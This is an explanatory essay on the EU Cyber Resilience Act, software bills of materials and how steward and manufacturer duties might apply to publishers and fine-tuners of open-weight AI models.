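# Steward duties and bills of materials for open-weight AI models

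## What are a software bill of materials, an open-source steward and an open-weight model?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components and how they depend on one another. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected hardware, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in each product's technical documentation from 11 December 2027. The CRA gives much lighter duties to open-source software stewards, organisations that sustain freely shared software that other firms build into their products. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download. Companies now build these models into products much as they have long done with open-source libraries, which raises the question of whether the law should treat the publishers of both similarly.

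Suppose a company that sells customer-service software downloads a language model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and builds it into its product. A small team made that model by fine-tuning a large laboratory's base model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Some months later, a researcher finds a way to make the base model ignore its safety training. The company's product is probably exposed too, because *One Leak Away* (2025), a study of such attacks, found strong evidence that fine-tuned models inherit these weaknesses from their base models.

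The laboratory knows about the flaw but not about the product. Hugging Face gives it a download count and a list of the models whose publishers have named its model as their base, but neither identifies the firms that built those models into something else. The small team knows which base it used, but it has no customers and so no customer list. The company's clients know the least. The company itself knows what it downloaded, but it knows about the base only if the team wrote that down and someone at the company read it.

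Something similar happened in March 2026, though no flaw was involved. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the news came out after Kimi employees examined the model, while *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership. The licensing was therefore apparently in order, but if someone had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 that week, Cursor's customers would have had no way of knowing that it might affect them.

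It is harder to say who must tell whom. Under the recitals of the CRA (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component should inform whoever makes or maintains that component, fix the problem and, where applicable, pass the fix on. Assuming that a model counts as a component, the information goes from the company towards the laboratory, but in the case above it has to go the other way. The laboratory can't settle the matter by withdrawing the model either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's observation that nobody can roll back all the existing copies once weights are public.

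### How an SBOM entry works

Software developers have the same problem with ordinary libraries, and the SBOM is meant to deal with it. The company's product also contains PyTorch, a widely used library for running AI models, whose package goes by the name "torch". An SBOM entry for the copy it ships could look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Producer (formerly "supplier") | PyTorch | Tells apart components that share a name |
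| Name | torch | Lets people recognise the component |
| Version | 2.5.1 | Picks out one release |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1 | Serves as a look-up key in databases |
| Hash (SHA-256) | ed231a4b…15cec03 | Shows whether the file has changed |
| Licence | BSD-3-Clause | Sets the terms of use |
| Dependency | The company's product includes torch | Places the component in the whole |

The product is invented, but the other values are real. PyTorch publishes version 2.5.1 as 17 files for different operating systems and versions of Python, each with its own hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The hash in the table, shortened here, belongs to the file for Python 3.12 on Linux machines with x86-64 processors. The licence identifier is the one given in *Package torch 2.5.1*, a page in the software catalogue of CERN, the physics laboratory. Even the first row takes some judgement,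 because OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a page in a public vulnerability database, includes another identifier that lists the same software under the Linux Foundation.

The entry is written so that a program can check it against a public list of known vulnerabilities. The program searches the list for the identifier without its version number, pkg:pypi/torch, and finds, among others, the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025). This record has the same identifier and gives the affected versions as everything before 2.6.0. It lists 38 such releases, the last of which is 2.5.1, so the program reports a match. The record also gives the fix, which is to upgrade to 2.6.0.

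The flaw matters to anyone who downloads models. PyTorch has a function for opening saved model files, with a setting that its documentation had described as safe. The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that even with that setting on, a file could run commands on the machine that opened it. OSV lists the severity as 9.3, or critical.

A match means that the product contains the affected version, but an attacker may not be able to reach the flaw. For example, a product that never uses that function to open outside files may be in no danger. Its producer can say so in a separate advisory, in a format such as Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), so that customers don't make an unnecessary repair.

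The entry for torch does not identify the base model, though. To look up the base model in the same way, the company would need an entry that names it, an identifier that some public database also uses, and a record of the flaw under that identifier. It would also need a remedy. A new release of torch can replace the old one, but a corrected base model would not fix the small team's fine-tune, which descends from the faulty one. Somebody would have to redo the fine-tuning on the corrected model.

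### The 2026 Minimum Elements

The current reference for what an entry should contain is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner organisations from 14 countries, including the United States. It replaces a list that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued in 2021. The new guidance states that it creates no new requirements and does not interpret EU law, although a department of the European Commission contributed to it.

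It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: the ones in the table above, with the hash and the algorithm behind it counted separately. The other nine describe the SBOM itself:

- who wrote it, with a digital signature;
- the date and time of its last update, and its own version number;
- the name and version of the data format;
- the name and version of the tool that generated it;
- the stage of the software's life at which the author generated it, for instance before or after the build.

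Ten of the 17 are new since 2021, including the hash, the licence and the signature. "Supplier Name" has become "Component Producer", because people disagreed about whether someone who only distributes software is its supplier. The distinction also applies to models, where the site that hosts a file, the team that fine-tuned the model and the laboratory that trained the base model could each be called the supplier.

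Under the 2021 list, an SBOM needed to include only top-level components. CISA and its partners now want it to list every component, down to the components of components, so that a recipient who doesn't find a vulnerable component in the SBOM can conclude that the product is unaffected. They also want authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. A company that doesn't know which base model its fine-tune came from would write "unknown". A company that knows but chooses not to disclose it has to mark the information as withheld, and customers may then treat the SBOM as incomplete.

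The document covers AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. It mentions model cards as a possible source of further data and refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 countries issued in May 2026. It also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, and it defines the hash as one computed from an executable file. Because weights are numbers, not code, a producer could read those two provisions as permission to omit them. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, similarly warns that an AI system's SBOM may contain nothing about its training data, pre-trained models, weights or configuration.

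### What an open-weight release contains

What the company downloaded from Hugging Face is a folder of files. A typical one holds:

- The weights, which are the numbers that training produced and make up nearly all of the download. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a format called safetensors over Python's older pickle format, because a pickle file can run code when somebody opens it.
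- A configuration file, which gives the model's architecture: how many layers it has, how large they are, and so on.
- A tokenizer, the vocabulary and rules that cut text into the pieces the model reads.
- Loading code, where the model needs its own. Many releases have none and rely on a shared library such as Hugging Face's transformers.
- A licence.
- A model card, the descriptive page that visitors see first.

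Of these, only the loading code is software in the usual sense, and an ordinary SBOM tool can handle it. The training data and training code are often missing entirely, and a model can be open-weight without them.

Most of what an outsider can learn about a model's origins is therefore on the card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as a text file named README.md that begins with structured fields, including the licence, training datasets and base model. The publisher fills these in, sometimes with help from the upload software. Completed fields are useful and machine-readable, but they are still the publisher's own statements. Ngo adds that cards follow no common standard and tend to lack the software package details that vulnerability management depends on. Firms adopt models despite these limitations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety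 training, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a fine-tuned model when they can see only part of the supplier's recipe.

### Fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies

Hugging Face recognises four ways in which one model can derive from another, and they leave different traces.

A fine-tune is a model made by training a base model further. If its publisher releases the complete set of weights, the fine-tune runs without the base model, and its files don't have to include any record of where they came from.

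An adapter is a small set of additional weights that works only with its base model. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends adapters to beginners and lists the exact base model and revision as critical documentation, because an adapter is useless with the wrong one. This dependence makes adapters the easiest derivatives to trace.

A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models into a new one, so it has several parents, and the base-model field on its card can list them all. (Practitioners also speak of "merging" an adapter into its base, which gives a single set of weights much like a fully fine-tuned model. The course notes use the word in that sense.)

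A quantised copy is the same model with its numbers stored less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face advises publishers to put such copies in a separate repository and link them to the original through the model card.

Each of these steps produces new files with new hashes. A hash can prove that the company's copy is the one the small team published, but not that the team started from the laboratory's model. Even a quantised copy, which behaves almost identically to its original, has a different hash. Establishing that one model descends from another therefore requires somebody's statement or an examination of the weights.

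### Regulatory duties and civil liability

Under the CRA, a manufacturer is whoever develops a product or has it developed and markets it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Manufacturers bear the law's full set of duties. In the case above, the manufacturer is the company selling customer-service software. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The recitals describe the regime for stewards as "light-touch and tailor-made", and in return stewards may not put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software they support. How the laboratory and the small team should be classified is much less clear.

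People sometimes speak of "steward liability", which confuses regulatory duties with civil liability. A regulatory duty binds a firm whether or not anyone is harmed, and a public authority enforces it. Market surveillance authorities do this for the CRA. Civil liability allows someone who has suffered damage to claim compensation. The main EU law on liability for defective products is separate from the CRA. It is Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products regardless of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive extends the definition of "product" to software, gives any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product a right to compensation, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

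Suppose the CRA's rules already applied. If the company shipped its product without an SBOM and nothing went wrong, an authority could act against it, but no client would have any damage to claim for. If a defect in the product harmed someone, the company could owe that person compensation even if its SBOM was faultless. The two regimes do overlap. According to the CRA's recitals, a manufacturer can be liable when a missing security update leads to damage, and the CRA also allows representative actions where a breach harms consumers collectively. But a legislator can extend one regime without the other. Open-weight developers could take on duties like a steward's without facing new claims from injured people, or face new claims without taking on those duties.

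The case leaves two questions open. One is what the law should require the laboratory and the small team, who gave their models away, to do for companies and clients they have never heard of. The other is about the record the company would need. An SBOM extended to AI, or AI bill of materials (AIBOM), would have to describe a model's training data, the models it derives from and its evaluations well enough for the company to look up its exposure to the base model as it now does for torch. Requiring such a record makes sense only if publishers can fill it in and somebody downstream can use it.

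## What does the Cyber Resilience Act require of stewards and manufacturers?

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the CRA had no category for stewards. It applied to software supplied in the course of a "commercial activity", and over the following year open-source groups worried that an authority might interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover software they gave away. ds9a.nl's *EU CRA*, a blog post on the final compromise, calls the worry justified. GitHub says in *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* that it lobbied with its partners to avoid unintended harm to open source.

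Lawmakers added that supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it. That change alone would have left the organisations behind a lot of important software with no duties, so lawmakers also created the category of steward, which has a short list of duties and faces no fines.

### Who counts as a steward

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the official text of the CRA, defines a steward in Article 3(14). An organisation must meet every condition in the definition.

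A steward must be a legal person, such as a company, a foundation or an association. *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, by the German industry cooperative OSADL, concludes that no individual can be a steward. Someone who maintains a library alone and makes no money from it therefore has no duties under the CRA, however many products contain the library.

A steward must also be someone "other than a manufacturer". According to the European Commission's summary of the rules, an organisation that places open-source software on the market has a manufacturer's duties, while one that only gives it systematic support has a steward's. Without this distinction, a foundation that publishes a free database under its own name could seem to be a manufacturer, because a manufacturer need not charge for its product.

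Whether an organisation is a steward or a manufacturer seems to be decided product by product. OSADL reads the definition as ruling out being both at once, but a flowchart in the Open Source Security Foundation's *Stewards Playbook* includes organisations that are "a steward or a manufacturer or both". According to Sorena AI's *FAQ item index*, a compliance vendor's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, the same organisation can be the steward of one product and the manufacturer of another, which reconciles the two readings.

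The organisation must also have the purpose of supporting the development of specific products, systematically and on a sustained basis, and it must ensure their viability. The products must be free and open-source software intended for commercial activities, for example as components of products that other firms sell. Under the recitals, sustained support includes hosting source code, running a collaboration platform, governing a project and steering its development. The recitals also mention companies that develop and publish open-source software "in a business context", so a steward need not be a charity.

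It is less clear how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. I think the article's wording already excludes the most casual supporters, since a company that fixes an occasional bug neither supports a project systematically nor keeps it viable. A harder case is a company that has hosted a project's code for years because it uses the software itself. The recitals' list includes hosting, but whether the company "ensures the viability" of the project depends on what would happen if it stopped. Such a company might not realise it is a steward until an authority asks to see its cybersecurity policy.

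### What counts as free and open-source software

Article 3(48) defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence provides all the rights needed to make it freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the software falls outside the definition and cannot have a steward. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's final guidance, "openly shared" means shared with the public, so code that only paying customers can see does not qualify. The definition is also awkward to apply to a file of weights because it refers to source code.

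Software that meets the definition may still be commercial. The recitals list several signs of commercial activity besides charging a price:

- selling technical support for more than it costs to provide;
- using the software as a platform through which to monetise other services;
- requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability;
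- accepting donations that exceed the costs of developing and providing the software, unless there is no intention of making a profit.

A project does not become commercial just because manufacturers fund it or because it has regular releases. Open-source development by a non-profit organisation is also non-commercial, as long as the organisation is set up to spend all its earnings, after costs, on non-profit objectives. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, such an organisation may remain a steward even if it monetises the software.

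### What the Commission's guidance adds

The Commission published its final guidance, Communication C(2026) 5252 and an annex, on 27 July 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) counts 67 practical examples and says the document doesn't change any duties or dates. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently, so companies will probably follow it as if it were binding.

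A draft had appeared on 3 March, and the Commission revised it before July. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes one change, on software updates. The points below that come from the draft are therefore good evidence of how the Commission approaches open source, but weaker evidence of the final wording.

The CRA does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source software that is "not under their responsibility". The draft addressed who is responsible in large projects, which have hundreds of contributors, some of whom can change the code without asking anyone. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the draft ties responsibility to control over publishing and governance rather than to commit rights (the technical permission to change the code). A volunteer would not become responsible for the software by approving other people's changes, but the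 body that decides what to release, and under whose name, probably would.

Another was the free community version. Suppose a company publishes a free edition of its database and sells an enterprise edition with more features. It is clearly the manufacturer of the enterprise edition. If only customers can see that edition's source code, it isn't open-source software on Orrick's account. The company's role for the free edition depends on whether it monetises that edition. According to Sorena AI's *CRA Open-Source Software FAQ* (2026), the draft distinguishes between support that a company sells separately and an edition that it reserves for paying customers. The recitals list selling support at a profit as a sign of commercial activity, but they don't list merely having another product for sale. The company could therefore be the steward of the free edition and the manufacturer of the enterprise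 edition, or the manufacturer of both.

### What stewards must do

Article 24 gives stewards three duties. The first is to have a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. The policy must foster secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities by the project's developers. It must cover how they document, address and fix vulnerabilities, and promote sharing information about them within the open-source community. It must also encourage developers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities voluntarily. However, the official reporting platform will handle voluntary reports only in a future phase, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (last updated October 2026).

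The article does not require the steward itself to fix vulnerabilities. Many stewards could not promise fixes, because the developers are volunteers or work for other companies.

The second duty is to cooperate with market surveillance authorities, at their request, to reduce the risks the software poses. An authority that gives its reasons can also demand the documented policy in a language it easily understands.

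The third duty, reporting, is narrower for stewards than for manufacturers. A steward must report an actively exploited vulnerability (one that reliable evidence shows an attacker has used), but only to the extent that the steward is involved in developing the software. It must report a severe security incident only to the extent that the incident affects systems the steward provides for development, such as a build server. A foundation that handles a project's trademarks and finances but takes no part in development would have little to report.

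The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team (CSIRT). A manufacturer must also inform affected users about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, whereas a steward must inform them only about severe incidents affecting its development systems. A steward that learns of an attack on its software must tell the authorities, but Article 24 does not oblige it to tell the companies that have built the software into products. If a researcher finds a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, the steward does not have to report it to anyone. In the case of the laboratory and the customer-service company, information has to travel downstream, so duties copied from Article 24 would help only through the general policy on sharing information.

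Open-source groups have found some of these duties hard to define. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a white paper by an open-source working group on what the steward role means in practice and how stewards relate to the projects they support. In Germany, *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von Open-Source-Software-Stewards* (Schoo, Kroker and colleagues, 2026) calls for more recognition and better conditions for stewards.

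### What an authority can do without fines

Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the CRA. The first published version mistakenly exempted them only from the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9", although the largest fines, including those for failing to report, are in paragraph 2. Read literally, it would have let an authority fine a steward up to €15 million for a late report. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the range to "paragraphs 2 to 9" in July 2025. The recitals add that member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards in place of fines.

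An authority can still investigate. If it finds that a steward has no adequate policy or has failed to report, Article 52(3) obliges the authority to require corrective action, which the steward must then take. The CRA sets out no next step if the steward refuses. Member states must lay down penalties for infringements, and these could presumably be non-financial. But the powers to order a withdrawal or recall fit poorly because they are aimed at products on the market. An authority worried about open-source software has far more leverage over the manufacturers that use it, because it can order them to correct their products or take them off the market.

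### What manufacturers must do

The company that sells customer-service software has many more duties. Before it places the product on the market, it must assess the cybersecurity risks, design the product to meet the CRA's essential requirements and write technical documentation. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the product complies and attach the CE mark.

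| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the product | Must meet the essential requirements, with a written risk assessment | Must have a policy that fosters secure development |
| SBOM | Required | Not required |
| Third-party components | Must exercise due diligence | No equivalent duty |
| Vulnerabilities | Must handle them for the support period, normally at least five years | Policy must foster effective handling, with no minimum period |
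| Exploited vulnerability | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation | Same deadlines, to the extent that it is involved in development |
| Severe incident | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification | Same deadlines, to the extent that the incident affects its development systems |
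| CE mark | Required | Not permitted |
| Maximum fine for these duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Article 24 does not mention the deadlines themselves. They come from Article 14, and ENISA applies them to both groups.

The support period can be shorter than five years if people will use the product for less time. *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an account of the July guidance by the Italian software firm noze, explains that the period must be longer if the product's expected lifetime is longer, although many people assume five years is always enough. Each security update must also stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

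The CRA exempts micro and small enterprises from fines only for missing the 24-hour deadline. An authority can fine them for other violations as it would any other manufacturer, taking their size into account when it sets the amount.

The SBOM is part of the manufacturer's work on vulnerabilities, and the Commission may specify its format and contents. Authorities may ask manufacturers in a particular product category for their SBOMs to assess how far the EU depends on certain components, especially open-source ones. The authorities pass on only anonymised and aggregated information to protect confidentiality. Regulators could eventually use this information to see which projects matter most, but a steward would not be able to learn from it who uses its project.

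Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. This duty also covers open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. The recitals suggest that manufacturers, depending on the risk, look for a CE mark, review the history of security updates, search vulnerability databases and run additional tests. Looking for a CE mark does not help with a steward's software, which cannot carry one.

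Manufacturers must report a component's vulnerabilities to its maintainer and share any fix, including when the component comes from a steward or a lone volunteer. In effect, the CRA makes companies that earn money from open-source software responsible for its security in their products, and requires them to share some of that security work with the projects.

### When the duties start

The CRA entered into force in December 2024, but most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, the day ENISA opened its reporting platform, and cover products already on the market. According to ENISA, a manufacturer need not retrospectively report an exploited vulnerability if it knew about the exploitation before that date. The other requirements will apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies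 them from then on. One example, which noze takes from the guidance, is adding a remote connection that opens new routes of attack.

Several sources also applied the September 2026 date to stewards. In late August, the Eclipse Foundation's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space* told open-source groups that mandatory reporting for manufacturers and stewards was 15 days away. Sorena AI gave the same date. ENISA's July factsheet, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), described the stewards' duty directly after the manufacturers' and gave no separate start date for it.

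Stewards' reporting duties apply from 11 December 2027. Article 71(2) sets earlier dates for Article 14, which contains the manufacturers' reporting duties, and for the chapter on the bodies that assess conformity. It sets no earlier date for Article 24(3), which contains the stewards' duty and applies parts of Article 14 to them. ENISA's October answers cite Article 71(2) and give the December date. One recital may have caused confusion because it gives September 2026 as the start date for "the reporting obligations" without distinguishing between manufacturers and stewards.

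### Voluntary security attestations

Since a steward's software can't carry the CE mark, every manufacturer that uses a popular library may have to repeat the same checks on it. Article 25 offers a way to share this work by allowing the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the CRA's requirements. According to the recitals, a manufacturer could start or pay for an attestation of a component it relies on, so the project need not bear the cost.

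The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. In early 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Free Software Foundation Europe were still gathering views through a survey circulated by the Eclipse Foundation. noze's calendar of past and forthcoming CRA measures, published after the July guidance, lists no act under Article 25. Once the Commission adopts one, the European Parliament and the Council will normally have two months to object before it can take effect.

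## Does the Cyber Resilience Act already cover open-weight models?

The CRA regulates hardware and software, but its text does not mention model weights. The duties, if any, of the laboratory in the customer-service example therefore depend on how four legal terms apply to its model: software, free and open-source software, placing on the market and substantial modification. Changing how just one term applies can move the laboratory from no duties to the full duties of a manufacturer.

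The European Commission has so far left open whether the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers open-weight models. Its March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, does not discuss AI models in its chapters on scope, open-source software and substantial modification. The introduction says only that later guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. Orrick reports the same about the final version, and neither Orrick nor cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes any passage on models.

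The January 2026 version of the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) has no heading on AI. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes answers on the Data Act and health records in the July version, but a newsletter on data law might well leave out an answer on AI. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that neither the final guidance nor the July FAQ addresses open-weight models.

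European Commission officials were drafting further guidance, a set of questions and answers on the CRA and the AI Act, and tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026, according to the minutes of a June meeting, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). The topics they listed include security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. These arise once both laws apply to a product, so the guidance may still not settle whether a model on its own is a product.

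### Are weights software?

The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". According to the European Commission's draft, code can generally mean machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes directly, or source code, the instructions that people write in a programming language. Weights are arrays of numbers that a separate program reads and computes with, so they are neither. On this reading, a laboratory that uploads only weights has not supplied software and can't be a manufacturer or a steward.

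The opposite reading is based on what weights do. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and similar across models, while nearly all the differences in their behaviour come from the weights. An engineer who wants the system to behave differently changes the weights, much as a programmer would change code. A cybersecurity law that covered the program but not the weights, which determine whether the system obeys a malicious instruction, would miss much of the risk.

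The CRA is meant to cover AI in some form. Article 12 deals with products that are also high-risk AI systems, and according to a recital, manufacturers of such products should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Garberding's (2026) lecture slides, *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, accordingly treat AI systems as products under the CRA. But an AI system includes the code that runs the model, so this doesn't tell us much about weights published without that code.

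The literal reading is awkward because it could make the CRA's scope depend on a model's file format. Python's pickle format stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, so opening such a file can run commands. The law firm CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that executed malicious code when loaded. A pickle file arguably consists of code, whereas the same weights saved as safetensors do not, so a developer could leave the CRA's scope by switching formats. This would encourage developers to use safetensors, which is safer, but lawmakers seem unlikely to have wanted the law to work this way.

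Most releases also contain a little ordinary code. A chat model usually comes with a template, written in a small scripting language, that arranges the conversation before the model processes it, and some models come with their own loading code. An authority could treat the whole release as one software product. Under the Commission's draft, a printer and its separately downloaded drivers are a single product because the printer can't work without them. Loading code likewise can't work without weights. The analogy is limited, though, because drivers are clearly software and weights may not be.

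The literal reading fits the definition's wording better than the functional one, which is closer to the law's purpose. A cautious developer would assume that a complete release, with its template and any loading code, is software.

The answer also matters to a manufacturer that downloads the model. Under the CRA, a "component" is software or hardware, and an SBOM is a record of components. If weights aren't software, the manufacturer could argue that its SBOM doesn't have to list them. CMS presumes that manufacturers will in practice need a bill of materials for machine learning too, but it cites no provision. The European Commission told its expert group that SBOMs under the CRA are only for handling vulnerabilities. That purpose favours listing the model, because the manufacturer will have to handle the model's vulnerabilities along with those in the rest of the product.

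### What is the source code of a model?

Even if weights are software, a laboratory can be a steward only if its model also meets the CRA's definition of free and open-source software. That definition refers to source code, and nobody has settled what a model's source code is.

The source code of an open-weight model could be the weights themselves, since they are what people edit. The European Commission's draft gives this view some support, because it says users need the source code since otherwise "it is not practically possible to modify or meaningfully reuse the software". The small team in the example modified and reused the laboratory's model without needing the training data or the training code.

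Alternatively, weights could be more like a compiled program, with the training code and data as its source. Someone who has only the weights can adjust the model but can't remove a poisoned document from the training data and retrain the model. The recitals also describe open-source software as developed, maintained and distributed openly. A laboratory that trains a model in private and then publishes the weights does only the distribution openly.

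The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, took a position between these two in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. A developer must share the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not necessarily all the data. When OSI tested the definition on existing models, OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. OSI's *EU AI Act and CRA*, a page of deadlines and resources, points readers to the definition. The definition has no legal force under the CRA, but a court looking for an accepted meaning of "source code" in AI would find few alternatives.

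A developer that wants to be a steward must also persuade an authority that its model's weights, which are numbers, are code, and specifically source code. The draft describes source code as instructions and statements in a programming language. An authority could accept the functional argument for calling weights software and still consistently reply that their source is the training code and data.

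The draft requires that people can use the software "without undue restriction" but doesn't list acceptable licences. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT clearly qualify, and a licence for research use only clearly doesn't. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 probably doesn't qualify either, because it bans certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission.

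Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a closer case. It adds one requirement to the MIT licence, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. An authority could reasonably accept the licence as open-source, because everyone may still use the model for any purpose and some established open-source licences also require visible attribution.

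The definition requires source code to be open to the public, so a laboratory that releases its weights only to applicants it approves would fall outside it, whatever its licence allows them to do with the weights.

A company that fails this test can still be covered by the CRA, but not as a steward. Software that isn't open source can be commercial even if it is free of charge. The draft refers to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which supply is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Authorities consider factors such as how regularly the supplier provides such products and what it intends. A company that gives away a model under a restrictive licence to win customers would probably count as the model's manufacturer, and would have to carry out a conformity assessment or risk fines. A university that published the same model for research would probably have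 no duties.

### Free weights and paid hosting

Many laboratories give away a model's weights and charge for access to the same model on their own servers. The hosted service is not a product under the CRA. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the final guidance excludes software that users only access remotely. But income from hosting might still make the free download commercial, in which case the laboratory would be a manufacturer.

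The European Commission's draft includes examples of free software that counts as placed on the market and free software that does not. A free VPN application counts if users can pay through it for additional servers, and so does a free marketplace application through which people buy goods. A company that publishes a free JavaScript library and also uses it in a product it sells has not placed the library on the market, but is the library's steward.

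Open weights seem closer to the library than to the VPN application, which customers use to reach the paid servers. Someone who downloads a model need not buy anything from the laboratory, and someone who buys hosted access does not need the download, so if anything the two compete. The final guidance also addresses free "community" editions of paid software, whose status the CRA's text left unclear. Orrick reports that a company offering a free version and an almost identical paid one is the steward of the free version.

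A commercial motive does not seem to be enough to make the release of a model commercial under the Act, even if every company that spends a fortune on training a model and gives it away has one. The release attracts developers, and some of them later pay for hosting. But under the recitals, authorities should not consider how anyone financed the development of open-source software, and the test in the draft is whether access to the software itself depends on payment. If the hope of attracting customers were enough, the release by the company with the JavaScript library would probably count as commercial too.

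Some laboratories could lose this argument because of how they release their weights. If large companies must buy a licence to use the weights, the laboratory is charging a price. If a laboratory requires contact details before download and uses them for marketing, the release resembles the draft's example of a free fitness app that requires users' data for advertising. If a laboratory bundles its weights with a program for buying hosted access, the release is similar to the VPN example.

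Even a laboratory that avoids all this is not necessarily a steward, because it may not support its model for long enough. In most of the draft's examples of companies that are stewards of free components, the company actively maintains the component. According to the draft, a publisher that doesn't meet the definition of a steward may have no obligations at all. Laboratories often publish a model, answer questions about it for a few weeks and move on to the next. If hosting the files counts as support, as the recitals suggest, such a laboratory might narrowly qualify. If an authority expects anything like maintenance, many open-weight models have neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

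The Act probably imposes no obligations on sites like Hugging Face. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer downloads a hobbyist's library from a public package repository, and neither the hobbyist nor the repository has any obligations.

### Does fine-tuning make someone a manufacturer?

CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" that someone has substantially modified a product, and concludes that the fine-tuner then has a manufacturer's duties. It gives no argument, and the claim seems too broad.

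A substantial modification is a change made to a product after it is placed on the market that affects its compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which its manufacturer assessed it. Anyone who makes such a change becomes a manufacturer only if they also make the modified product available on the market. The small team in the example doesn't meet this condition if it publishes its fine-tune under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. If the team is just a few individuals, with no company or association behind it, it can't be a steward either.

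Read literally, the definition of substantial modification doesn't apply to a fine-tune of a steward's model. A laboratory that is a steward has never placed its model on the market and need not have assessed it for any purpose, so there is no earlier assessment to compare the fine-tune with. The European Commission's draft is less strict. Under the draft, a firm that sells support for someone else's open-source software may be placing that software on the market if it substantially modifies it in the process.

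If the definition does apply, whether a change is a substantial modification depends on its effect on risk, not its size. In the draft's examples, an update that lets a monitoring dashboard control machines is a substantial modification, and so is a small feature that stores login tokens on the user's device if nobody had assessed the risk of theft. An update that switches on features the manufacturer had already assessed is not. By that standard, fine-tuning a general model to answer customers more politely would usually change the risk little, but training it to issue refunds or open customer files would create new routes of attack.

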